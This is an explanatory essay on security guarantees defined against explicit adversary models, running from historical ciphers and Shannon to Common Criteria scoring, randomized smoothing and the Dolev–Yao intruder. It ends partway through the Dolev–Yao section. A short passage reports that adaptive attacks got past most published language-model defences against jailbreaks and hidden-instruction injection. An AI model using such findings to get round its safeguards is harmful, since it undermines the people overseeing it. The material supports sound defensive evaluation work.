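# Security guarantees relative to an explicit adversary model, and what they would mean for AI systems

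## From "no attack found" to a claim about every attack of a stated kind

A security guarantee relative to an explicit adversary model is a claim that no attacker of a described kind can defeat a system, provided that certain listed assumptions hold. The adversary could be a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a piece of software. An adversary model describes what the adversary wants, what it can see and do, and what it cannot do. Cryptographers worked out most of the theory over the past half-century. People concerned with AI safety have since taken an interest in guarantees of the same form, but the adversary whose abilities they need to bound may be the AI system they want to vouch for.

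Before such guarantees existed, people trusted a cipher because skilled codebreakers had attacked it and failed. The reasons for wanting a stronger basis for trust come from the history of ciphers, which takes a few terms to explain.

### Ciphers, keys and protocols

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. A key, which is a secret word or number, selects one of many possible scramblings, and anyone who has the key can undo the scrambling. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) gives an example of the Vigenère cipher from a course for French officers. The key is a word, and each of its letters sets how far to move one letter of the message along the alphabet: A means no move, B one place, C two. With the key BAC, repeated along the message, the order *détruisez le tunnel* ("destroy the tunnel") becomes EEVSUKTEBMEVVNPFL. The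 receiver moves each letter back. An enemy who tries to recover the message without the key is doing cryptanalysis.

Sender and receiver share one key here, so somebody has to carry it from one to the other beforehand. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed public-key encryption to avoid this. Each user lists an enciphering key in a public directory and keeps a deciphering key private, so anyone can send the user an encrypted message but only the user can read it. The scheme is safe only if nobody can compute the private key from the public one with feasible effort, and Diffie and Hellman could only suggest ways to build such a pair.

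Diffie and Hellman did have a protocol, meaning a fixed procedure by which two or more parties exchange messages to achieve some goal. Theirs lets two strangers agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Everyone knows a prime number $q$ and a suitable base $\alpha$. Each party picks a secret number $X$ and publishes $Y = \alpha^X \bmod q$, the remainder after dividing $\alpha^X$ by $q$. Each then raises the other's published number to the power of their own secret, modulo $q$, and both get the same result, which is the key. With $q = 11$, $\alpha = 2$ and secrets 3 and 4, the published numbers are 8 and 5, and both parties get 4. The obvious attack is to work backwards from a published number to its secret exponent, which is called computing a discrete logarithm. This is easy for numbers this small. For a $q$ of 200 binary digits, Diffie and Hellman estimated that the users would need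 at most 400 multiplications and the eavesdropper about $10^{30}$ operations, if the best method then known was close to the best possible.

### Certification by attack

For a long time, the usual argument that a cipher was secure was that it had many keys. Diffie and Hellman describe how writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries cited enormous numbers of keys, and how even the algebraist Cardano was misled by this reasoning.

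Simple substitution, in which each letter of the alphabet is always replaced by the same other letter, shows the mistake. There are 26! ways of assigning the letters, roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$. Claude Shannon calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that a machine testing a million keys a second would take trillions of years to find the right one. Yet Kerckhoffs solves such a cryptogram by hand from one line of French. Its most common letter is B, so B probably stands for E. The word BOB must then be *été*, so O stands for T. A lone letter before *été* can only be *a*, and the rest of the sentence (*il a été difficile de lire ses lettres*) follows in a few more steps.

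The codebreaker guesses one letter at a time and never tries whole keys, so each guess can rule out an enormous number of keys at once. Shannon noted that 88 guesses would be enough if each one halved the remaining possibilities. The number of keys is a sound estimate of the work needed to try them all, but no competent enemy would use that attack.

Mathematical proof fell into disrepute as codebreakers kept defeating ciphers backed by this kind of argument. Diffie and Hellman call its replacement certification by cryptanalytic attack, and they credit the idea to Kerckhoffs. He had been startled to find French professors recommending, for use in war, systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker would break in under an hour. His first requirement for a military cipher was that it be materially, if not mathematically, indecipherable. His second was that the method could fall into enemy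 hands without harm, so that security would depend on keeping the key secret.

Kerckhoffs's best example was the Vigenère cipher. Most of the small courts of Germany and Italy used it for nearly three centuries, and the French war ministry was still using it after 1870. People called it "the indecipherable cipher", and a pamphleteer boasted in 1793 that nobody without the key word could read a letter written in it, even if the whole world saw it. But the cipher is easy to break once a codebreaker works out the length of the key. With a three-letter key, every third letter is shifted by the same amount, so the most frequent letter in each of the three groups probably stands for E, which reveals the shift. Officers at Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, learned to choose keys of three to five letters, which Kerckhoffs estimated would take barely half an hour to break.

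For much of that time, "no attack found" meant that the people vouching for the cipher did not know how to attack one. Kerckhoffs blamed the neglect of codebreaking and wanted officers to learn it. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reprint of the English translation, read the whole work as a plea for publishing attacks. By the 1970s, attack by experts had become a professional standard for testing ciphers. Diffie and Hellman describe the ultimate test as an attack by skilled cryptanalysts under the conditions that favour them most, such as letting them choose messages and see the resulting ciphertexts.

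This is a far better test than counting keys. Few ciphers survive it, so survival carries real information.

### Shannon's objection

In his 1949 paper, Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued that it was not enough for a cipher to resist the standard methods of attack, even when experts did the testing, because "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily". Many designers had built ciphers to withstand every method of their day, and codebreakers had responded by inventing new ones. Shannon had already set down the substance of the paper in a classified report of 1945, according to Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*.

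He framed the matter as a game with two moves. The designer chooses a system, the cryptanalyst learns which one, and the cryptanalyst then chooses a method of attack. Write $W(S, A)$ for the average work that method $A$ needs to break system $S$. A cryptanalyst with a free choice takes the cheapest method, so the strength of the system is

$$\min_{A} W(S, A),$$

where $A$ ranges over all methods, including those that nobody has thought of yet. The designer's task is to choose $S$ so that this minimum is as large as possible.

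Testers can find the least effort needed to break a system only among the attack methods they have tried. That figure is never lower than the true minimum and may be far higher, and it can only stay the same or fall as new methods are found. Testing therefore gives an upper bound on a system's strength, but the designer needs a lower bound.

"No attack found" means that particular people tried a finite set of methods for a limited time and failed. A security claim has the form "every adversary in class $C$ fails, except with a stated small probability, if assumptions $H$ hold". Such a claim needs a proof, because no number of failed attempts can establish a statement about every member of an unlimited class. A single attack from inside the class refutes the claim if it succeeds with more than the stated probability while the assumptions hold. A successful attack from outside the class breaks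 the system without refuting the claim.

Shannon suggested two ways of establishing a lower bound on the work needed to break a cipher. One was to describe the cryptanalyst's methods generally enough to cover anything he might do, then build a system that resists this general method. Shannon began this work by observing that elementary ciphers were weak because an analyst could guess a small part of the key and check that guess separately. A good cipher should therefore make every letter of ciphertext depend on a large part of the key, so that no small part can be checked separately. He conceded that he could not define these ideas precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

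Any description of attack methods may fail to cover the next one. Later cryptographers kept Shannon's aim but described the adversary's situation instead, specifying what it can observe, what it can send and how much computing it can do. Within those limits, the adversary may use any method. This description is called an adversary model, and it defines the class $C$ that a security claim covers.

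Shannon's other suggestion was to design the cipher so that breaking it is equivalent to, or requires, solving a problem already known to be laborious. His example was a large system of complicated simultaneous equations. If every way of breaking the cipher also yields a solution to the equations, the designer doesn't need to foresee each attack, because none can be easier than solving the equations.

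Diffie and Hellman could show that anyone who computes discrete logarithms can break their key exchange, which identifies one attack. A proof of the converse, that anyone who breaks the exchange can compute discrete logarithms, would reassure the designer, but Diffie and Hellman said they had none. They reported only that they saw no way to find the key without first finding one of the secret exponents, which is still only "no attack found".

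Cryptographers now use the term reduction for an argument that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve a problem known to be laborious. People mostly know that a problem is laborious because able mathematicians have worked on it without success. Reductions therefore still rely on certification by attack, but the attacks are on a handful of old problems instead of every new cipher.

### Unlimited and limited computation

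The one-time pad is a cipher whose security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. Its key is a random sequence of letters as long as the message, and each key letter determines how far to shift one letter of the message. Nobody ever uses the key again. Suppose an enemy intercepts XMD. The message was NOW if the key was KYH, and THE if the key was EFZ. Every three-letter word corresponds to exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely, so the enemy can try every key and still learn nothing about which word was sent.

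Shannon gave this property an exact definition, perfect secrecy: for every message $M$ and every ciphertext $E$, the probability of $M$ after the enemy has seen $E$ equals its probability before. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(M)\,P(E \mid M)}{P(E)},$$

so the two probabilities agree whenever $P(E \mid M) = P(E)$, which means that each ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message was. From this he derived the price. Every message must be able to produce every ciphertext that can occur. Starting from one fixed message, different ciphertexts require different keys. There are at least as many ciphertexts as messages, since otherwise the receiver could not tell messages apart. Hence there must be at least as many keys as messages. The same count explains why nobody may use a pad twice: the number of possible pairs of messages is the square of the number of keys.

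Diffie and Hellman call such a cipher unconditionally secure because it withstands any cryptanalysis, so the class of adversaries includes every codebreaker, with any machine and any amount of time. It requires as much secret key as the total length of everything one will ever send. Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when there are few possible messages.

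Kerckhoffs believed that no cipher with a public method could be mathematically indecipherable. The one-time pad, whose method is public, is a counterexample. But he was right about the ciphers he wanted, because he also required a key that officers could memorize.

Nearly all other encryption has only computational security, which means that an enemy with unlimited computing power could break it, but doing so takes too much computation in practice. For simple substitution on English, Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to leave only one sensible solution. After that, the enemy needs only enough computation to find it. Public-key encryption can only ever be computationally secure, because the published key determines the private one, and an enemy with unlimited time could search through the candidates until one fitted. A guarantee for such a system has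 to limit the adversary's computing and rest on some problem being hard within that limit. Diffie and Hellman expected the young theory of algorithms to help show that such problems are hard, and thought that proof might in time become the best way to certify a cipher again.

Even unconditional security covers only what its definition mentions. Shannon's smallest example is a pad for two messages, "yes" and "no". Under one key, "yes" is sent as 0 and "no" as 1, and the other key reverses this. An enemy who sees a 0 learns nothing about the answer, but one who can change it to a 1 in transit reverses the answer under either key, without knowing what it was. Perfect secrecy covers only the reading of messages. Diffie and Hellman treat protection against forged or altered messages as a separate problem, authentication, with its own adversaries.

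## What an adversary model states

Shannon's one-time pad, used to encrypt "yes" or "no", is secure against an enemy who only listens but not against one who can alter messages, so any claim that a cipher is secure has to describe the enemy. The description must be exact enough that a reader can check a proof against it and an attacker can tell what would count as breaking the system.

### The parts of a model

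*Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives the example of a terminal that asks for a pass number. The document is the manual for laboratories that certify products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of computer products. Users choose a number of four to six digits, and the system rejects numbers that repeat a digit or run in sequence, such as 76543. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but the count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock.

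A model of this attacker starts with a goal, definite enough that everyone can tell whether the attacker has reached it. Here the goal is to log in as one particular user. The model also specifies an interface, which is the set of actions the adversary can take on the system and the responses it can see. This adversary types numbers at a terminal and sees whether the terminal accepts them. The model also specifies what the adversary knows. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs assume that the adversary knows everything about the system except the secret, so this one knows the rules for pass numbers and the timing of the lock. The model then limits the adversary's resources, such as time, computing power or copies of a device. Suppose this adversary has eight hours at one terminal. Finally, the model lists exclusions, which are things the designer assumes the adversary cannot do at all, such as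 filming the user's fingers or bribing an administrator.

These parts define a class of adversaries $K$ and a game $G$. The game is a procedure with fixed rules. The system starts in a stated condition, the adversary acts through the interface until its resources run out, and a rule decides whether it has won. A security claim then has the form

$$\text{for every } A \in K:\quad \Pr[A \text{ wins } G] \le e, \quad \text{provided that } H \text{ holds,}$$

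where $e$ is a stated probability, preferably small, and $H$ is a list of assumptions.

The worst case for the terminal is a user who picks a number with only four digits. There are $10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7 = 5040$ numbers with four different digits, and 14 of them are rising or falling sequences, which leaves 5026. Let $H$ be the assumption that the user picks among these at random. The adversary can make 480 guesses in eight hours, and it learns from each refusal only that one number is wrong. It therefore wins with probability at most $480/5026$, or about 9.6%. This bound holds for every strategy, because the argument doesn't depend on the order of the guesses.

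The guarantee also fails easily. If users pick birthdays, $H$ is false and the figure of 9.6% no longer applies. The calculation was correct for an adversary with one terminal, but the lock is on the terminal, the terminals are widely spread, and nobody controls physical access to them. An adversary who can use ten at once gets 4,800 guesses in the same eight hours and wins about 95% of the time.

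### Stronger and weaker adversaries

Diffie and Hellman sorted attacks on ciphers by what the codebreaker knows and can do. In a ciphertext-only attack, the codebreaker has the intercepted messages and general knowledge, such as how often each letter occurs in the language. In a known-plaintext attack, the codebreaker also has some plaintext with the matching ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker can submit messages and examine the resulting ciphertext.

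Diffie and Hellman had practical reasons for taking stronger attacks seriously. A company may encrypt a press release and publish it a week later, which gives an eavesdropper matching plaintext and ciphertext. Someone who sends a business proposal to a competitor may cause the competitor to encrypt it for transmission to headquarters, which comes close to a chosen-plaintext attack.

The Vigenère cipher shows how much these differences matter. A codebreaker with only ciphertext has to find the length of the key and then count letter frequencies. One who knows that EEVSUKTEBMEVVNPFL begins with *détruisez* can work out the key directly. D became E, E stayed the same and T became V, so the shifts are 1, 0 and 2, and the key is BAC. One who can choose a message submits AAAAAA and gets back BACBAC, which is the key repeated. A one-time pad survives all of these attacks because matching pairs reveal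 only the key letters for those messages, and nobody uses those letters again.

The attacks form an order because an attacker with more access can always imitate one with less. A chosen-plaintext attacker can choose ordinary messages, which gives the same access as a known-plaintext attack, and a known-plaintext attacker can ignore the plaintext and use only the ciphertext. Each class of adversaries therefore contains the weaker ones, so a bound proved for every chosen-plaintext attacker also holds for the other two classes. Conversely, if a ciphertext-only attack breaks a cipher, the two stronger kinds of attacker can break it too.

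A designer should therefore prove security against the strongest adversary the system can withstand, while an attack is more damaging the less access it needs. Diffie and Hellman added that stronger adversary models also make a cipher easier to assess, since many ciphers that are hard to analyse from ciphertext alone fail immediately when the analyst can use plaintext.

A claim also becomes stronger when $e$ is smaller, when $H$ assumes less, or when the adversary has an easier goal, such as learning anything about a message instead of recovering all of it. Some pairs of adversary models cannot be ranked. An adversary with a year of access to a keypad and an adversary with ten minutes and a screwdriver can each do things that the other cannot, so a proof of security against one does not imply security against the other.

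### Known attacks, likelihood and motive

An adversary model limits an attacker's access and resources but not the method of attack, so a list of known attacks is not an adversary model. Suppose a team tests the pass-number terminal against guessing in numerical order, guessing popular numbers first and guessing at random, and all three fail in an hour-long test. That result covers three strategies, whereas the bound of 60 guesses in 5026 for the same hour covers every strategy. Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators should think in terms of access and resources even where no proof is available, and they must consider any possible attack, whatever its method.

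The probability $e$ is conditional on an attack. The figure of 9.6% is the chance of success for an adversary who spends eight hours at the terminal, whether or not such a person exists. It is also different from the rate at which the system fails in ordinary use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an adversary who can work out which input fails will succeed every time.

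Motive is harder to separate from the model, because people choose models with motives in mind. Common Criteria distinguishes three things that an attacker's motivation might indicate. The first is how likely an attack is, but nobody can derive a probability from motivation except at the extremes. The second is how much the protected asset is worth, but that value is subjective. The third is how much expertise and equipment the attacker would be willing to use, which belongs in the model as resources. Once the designer has fixed the resources, a further guess about motive doesn't change the claim, though it may help someone decide whether the claim is worth paying for.

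### Grading attackers with points

Certification laboratories need to compare attackers with different kinds of resources, and Common Criteria provides a points table for this. Evaluators score an attack on the time it takes to find and carry out, and on the expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. The total, called the attack potential, falls into one of five bands.

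| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels of vulnerability analysis the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | none |

Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) between two weeks and a month (4 points). The expert needs documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3), some weeks of access to the product (4), and specialised equipment such as tools for measuring power consumption (4). The total of 21 is in the High band. A product vulnerable to this attack can still pass at level 4, which requires resistance to attackers of Moderate potential, but it fails at level 5.

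Now suppose the expert publishes a program that carries out the attack in an afternoon on an ordinary computer. A layman using it scores 1 for brief access and 0 for expertise, time, public information and standard equipment. The total drops from 21 to 1, and the product fails at every level even though it hasn't changed. The manual mentions free attack tools of this kind as a case in which expertise stops mattering.

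The pass-number terminal also scores 1. Trying all 5026 numbers at one terminal takes about 84 hours, and finding a valid one takes 42 on average, so the attack takes less than a week (1 point). It needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. The manual also gives a score of 1, but then describes the attack as too easy to rate as Basic, even though its own table starts the Basic band at 0.

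Product developers choose in advance which attackers a product is supposed to resist. Common Criteria certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, and each level corresponds to a level of vulnerability analysis (Common Criteria, 2025). Assurance level 4 requires level 3 analysis, which means the product must resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. Only assurance levels 6 and 7 require resistance to attackers with High potential.

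The numbers are conventions. Common Criteria acknowledges that nobody has proved them mathematically and that they may need adjusting for particular technologies. Smart card evaluators already use other tables. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, they score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, and a card counts as resistant to High attackers only if every successful attack scores at least 31 points, compared with 25 in the general table. The tables may change again. *May 2026* (2026), from the standards seller iTeh, announced a new edition of the international standard for this methodology, but certificates numbered 2026 in *Current certifications*, a list from the evaluation laboratory Combitech, still cite the 2022 manual.

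The points table is a real adversary model. It defines a class of attackers by a limit on total points and allows any combination of resources within that limit, so an attacker can make up for less expertise with more time. The evidence behind a certificate is weaker than the model, however, because it still comes from certification by attack, in which evaluators look for attacks, try them and score the ones that work. This analysis does not cover weaknesses in the encryption algorithms themselves.

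### Which assumptions a goal needs

A proof about a protocol shows that the assumptions in $H$ are enough, but it may assume more than it needs. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) shows how to find the smallest sets of assumptions that suffice. Its adversary controls the network and can read, block, replay and invent messages, but cannot undo encryption or forge a signature without the key.

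Their first example is a challenge and a signed response. B wants to be sure of having just spoken with A. So B sends A a challenge $N$, which should be a number never used before, and A replies with a signature on $N$ and both names:

$$B \to A:\ N \qquad\qquad A \to B:\ \mathrm{sig}_{A}(N, A, B).$$

B accepts if the signature matches A's public key. B's goal is to establish that A answered this challenge after B sent it. The candidate assumptions are that A's signing key is secret, that B's signing key is secret, and that $N$ is fresh.

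To find out which assumptions B needs, Mittal and Thakkar list the attacks that can make the goal fail and, for each attack, the assumptions that would rule it out. They call these assumptions the attack's stopping set.

In a forgery, the adversary has A's key, receives $N$ and signs the reply itself, without A taking part. Of the candidate assumptions, only the secrecy of A's key rules this out.

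In a replay, B reuses a challenge $N$ that A has already signed, and the adversary sends B the signature it kept from that earlier exchange. The signature is genuine, but A made it before B sent the current challenge. Keeping the keys secret doesn't prevent this attack, because the adversary doesn't need to steal one. B can prevent it only by using a fresh $N$ each time.

Both assumptions are therefore necessary. They are also sufficient, because only A can sign with A's key if it is secret, and A cannot have signed a fresh number before B sent it. B's key does not need to be secret. The adversary also cannot send B's challenge back to B and use the answer, because B would sign the names in the opposite order and then reject the result.

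In a third attack, the adversary forges A's reply as before and also forges B's reply in a separate session where A challenges B. This attack uses both stolen keys, so keeping either one secret would prevent it. The plain forgery can be prevented only by keeping A's key secret, so any set of assumptions that prevents it also prevents the double forgery. Mittal and Thakkar therefore discard any attack whose stopping set contains the stopping set of another attack, and they call the remaining attacks minimal.

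A second protocol does offer a choice. A and B share two secret keys, and A answers by encrypting $N$ and both names under $k_1$ and then encrypting the result under $k_2$. A forger needs both keys, so the secrecy of either one stops the forgery, and there is no simpler forgery that uses only one. A replay still works if $N$ is not fresh. The requirement is

$$N \text{ is fresh} \quad\text{and}\quad (k_1 \text{ is secret} \ \text{ or } \ k_2 \text{ is secret}).$$

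This gives two minimal answers, $\{k_1 \text{ secret}, N \text{ fresh}\}$ and $\{k_2 \text{ secret}, N \text{ fresh}\}$. Neither assumes less than the other. Their shared assumption, that $N$ is fresh, isn't enough by itself. An engineer who can afford to put one key in tamper-resistant hardware can choose either key.

A set of assumptions suffices exactly when it contains at least one member of the stopping set of every minimal attack. There is a single smallest set exactly when each minimal attack has only one assumption that stops it. The rule rests on the earlier ordering in reverse. Every extra assumption removes some of the runs the adversary could have brought about, so assuming more can never make a goal fail.

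A single search can miss some minimal attacks. CPSA, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, finds the forgery when it starts with no assumptions, and then stops. It finds the replay only if it assumes that A's key is secret. Mittal and Thakkar therefore query such a program with one candidate set after another. For 18 goals in ten protocols, their answers matched those from checking every possible set with the same program. The match is evidence that the method is correct, but it would not reveal an error in the program.

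One of the ten was the public-key extension of Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to network services. In 2005 researchers found that an insider could relay another client's request under the insider's own name and learn the session keys. There were two competing repairs, and a program could confirm in seconds that both stopped the attack. The debate was over what each one relied on. In Mittal and Thakkar's simplified model of the repair that was adopted, one stated assumption is unnecessary for the client to authenticate the server.

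An assumption that is unnecessary for one goal may be essential for another, so the result doesn't show that publishing B's key is safe. It also holds only for the listed candidates and for a bounded scenario with perfect cryptography.

### Claims that an observation can refute

Mittal and Thakkar prove that A's key must stay secret by exhibiting the forgery. This need is relative to their adversary, who can have any key not assumed to be secret. The proof does not establish whether a real attacker will ever get A's key. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that experience can never refute a claim that a security measure is needed against real attackers.

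Herley's argument concerns the set $Y$ of passwords that nobody will ever guess. A successful guess shows that a password isn't in $Y$, but no observation can show that a password is in $Y$, because someone may guess it tomorrow. The claim that a random password of more than 40 characters is sufficient for safety means that all such passwords are in $Y$, so a single guessed password of this kind refutes it. The claim that such a password is necessary means that everything in $Y$ is of this kind. Refuting that would require showing that a shorter password is in $Y$, which is impossible. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the necessity claim, because an attack could still come.

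Assumptions about the adversary divide in the same way. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot carry out some computation, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But no observation will show that a designer was wrong to assume attackers can do something, such as steal the file of scrambled passwords. Defenders keep adding measures in response to new attacks and have no corresponding reason to drop any.

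Each security rule is sufficient against some attack, and people come to treat all of the rules as necessary, although nobody can follow them all. Herley's example is the rule that people should use a different password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, including which password belongs to which account, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 places of π.

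The advice to prove security against the strongest possible adversary has a drawback. The resulting claim also holds for weaker adversaries, but the system may include defences against attacks that no one was going to make, and nobody will find out that they were unnecessary. How much that matters depends on the effort the defences require. Herley points out that a formal proof or a better protocol takes most of its effort once, whereas a password rule takes effort from every user indefinitely. Excess strength is little burden in the first case. For the second, he suggests stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so the value of lifeboats has to be judged on sinking ships.

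The general form of a security claim falls on the safer side of Herley's distinction because it asserts only that the assumptions in $H$ are sufficient. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), a philosophical paper, proposes that such claims should develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories did and Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems did.

### Threat models in machine learning

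Machine-learning researchers learned this lesson quickly and in public. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. An attacker might change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier reports a different object. Many researchers proposed defences, and most failed soon afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues traced much of the trouble to poor evaluation, and their first requirement was an adversary model, which this field calls a threat model. It specifies the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A common version limits the adversary to inputs $x'$ within a fixed distance of the original input $x$. The distance may be the largest change to any single pixel ($\ell_\infty$) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels ($\ell_2$).

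*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a defence without an adversary model is often either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify, and so doesn't meet the ordinary standard for a scientific claim. An adversary with no limits can break every defence, for example by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog or by altering the classifier's internal numbers. If the defender may decide afterwards which attacks were fair, they can reject any successful attack as unfair. An adversary model sets the limits in advance, so an attack either respects them or doesn't. If a paper claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in $\ell_2$ distance, an attack that succeeds with small $\ell_\infty$ changes outside that limit provides useful knowledge about the system but doesn't break the defence.

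Carlini and colleagues ask for tests with white-box access, meaning that the adversary knows everything about the classifier. Robustness to this adversary implies robustness to one who can only submit inputs and see outputs, for the same reason that security against chosen plaintext implies security against known plaintext. This implication holds only for claims about all adversaries in each class, and many defenders were misled because they applied it to the results of particular tests.

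The usual white-box attack uses the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to increase the classifier's error the most. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the nearby inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The attack then fails, and the defence looks robust against an adversary with full knowledge of the classifier. A weaker adversary without that knowledge may still succeed by submitting inputs and estimating the gradient from the outputs.

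In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, each within the threat model its own paper had stated. Seven of the nine relied on gradients being unhelpful to attackers. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

The pattern has since repeated with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve recent defences meant to stop users from coaxing out forbidden answers, or to stop instructions hidden in a document from redirecting the model. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attackers who adapted their method to each defence got past most of the defences in the great majority of attempts. The earlier evaluations had in effect tested the defences against a list of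 known attacks.

### A certificate for a classifier

A few defences come with a proof. The best known is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method builds a new classifier, $g$, from any classifier $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to every pixel value, runs $f$ on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. The noise for each value is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$.

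Suppose $f$ returns "cat" on a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies of an image, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ returns "cat" for every image within $\ell_2$ distance

$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16.

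The proof works because the noise blurs the difference between two nearby images. If an adversary moves the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves by $d$ as well, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The adversary would like the "cat" region, which holds a fraction $p$ of the old cloud, to hold as little as possible of the new one. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst case: the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the move is straight towards that boundary. In this case the "cat" fraction falls from $p$ to

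$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{s}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other region loses less. So "cat" keeps its majority whatever $f$ looks like inside.

This is a security claim of the general form. The class $K$ contains every adversary that can move the image by less than $R$, with complete knowledge of $f$ and unlimited computing power, and the game is to change the label that $g$ returns. As with the one-time pad, $H$ contains no hard mathematical problem. The probability $e$ arises because nobody knows $p$ exactly. The user estimates it by sampling, and the certificate may be wrong if the sample was unusually favourable. The user can make this chance small by taking a lower bound on $p$ that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence, but this limits how large a radius anyone can certify. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies come back as "cat",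 the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.99993, and with $s = 0.5$ the radius is about 1.9.

A distance $R$ of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary limited to this distance can switch one of them from 0 to 1 or change all of them by 0.003. Brightening the whole image by one of the 256 levels that screens usually display is a move of about 1.5, which is outside the certificate. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that turns a black patch white is also outside, at a distance of about 87. Rotating the image or shifting it sideways by a pixel will usually be far outside too, although a person would still recognise what it shows.

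Carlini and colleagues accept that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them as an exercise with clear rules. They argue that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic adversaries. The converse doesn't hold, so a certificate for small $\ell_2$ changes doesn't cover everything an attacker might do to a photograph. Nor does it cover adversaries who tamper with the training data or the classifier's internal numbers. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if $g$ labels the original cat a dog, it will do so throughout the certified radius.

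## The Dolev–Yao adversary, who controls the network

Randomized smoothing assumes a limit on how far an adversary can change an input. That assumption doesn't make sense for messages between computers, because anyone who controls a machine along the route can replace an entire message. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, designed ways for two computers to prove their identities to each other over a network, assuming an intruder on every path who could copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They acknowledged that this might seem extreme but considered it the only safe assumption.

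Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, defined this intruder exactly. Public-key encryption usually defeats an eavesdropper who only listens, but a "saboteur" who takes part in a badly designed protocol can still learn its secrets. Such attacks can be complicated and are easy to miss when arguing informally that a protocol is secure. Dolev and Yao wanted a model in which the question of whether a protocol is secure would have a definite answer.

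### The 1983 model

Write $E_X$ for the public operation that encrypts a message to user $X$, and $D_X$ for $X$'s private operation, which decrypts it. Each operation undoes the other,

$$E_X D_X = D_X E_X = 1,$$

where 1 stands for leaving a message unchanged.

Dolev and Yao assume that nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys and that encryption is unbreakable, so someone who sees $E_X(M)$ without having $D_X$ learns nothing about $M$. Real public-key encryption is only computationally secure, so cryptographers later replaced the assumption of unbreakable encryption with a limit on the adversary's computing power. Paulson, a computer scientist who has verified many protocols, explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the assumption is worth keeping because no protocol can be secure if its encryption fails, and the model is for finding attacks that succeed without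 breaking the encryption.

The saboteur, $Z$, can obtain any message that crosses the network. He is a legitimate user with his own pair of operations, so he can start a conversation with anyone, and other users may start conversations with him. He can take as long as he likes to analyze the messages he collects. His goal is to learn a secret text $M$ that one honest user sends to another.

The saboteur's interface therefore includes the honest users as well as the network. Honest users answer any message that has the right form, whoever sent it, and most of the attacks below work by getting one of them to decrypt something for him.

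Since $Z$ can destroy messages, a Dolev–Yao proof cannot show that a protocol ever finishes, only that nothing goes wrong if it does. The proof also doesn't cover burglary, bribery or blackmail. Paulson recalls that Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, told him in 1997 never to forget these "three B's".

### Three ways to send a secret

Dolev and Yao introduce the problem with three small protocols. Each message consists of the sender's name, an encrypted text and the receiver's name. The two names are outside the encryption, like names on an envelope, so anybody can rewrite them.

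In the plainest protocol, $A$ sends $M$ to $B$, and $B$ sends it back as a receipt:

$$A \to B:\ (A,\ E_B(M),\ B) \qquad\qquad B \to A:\ (B,\ E_A(M),\ A).$$

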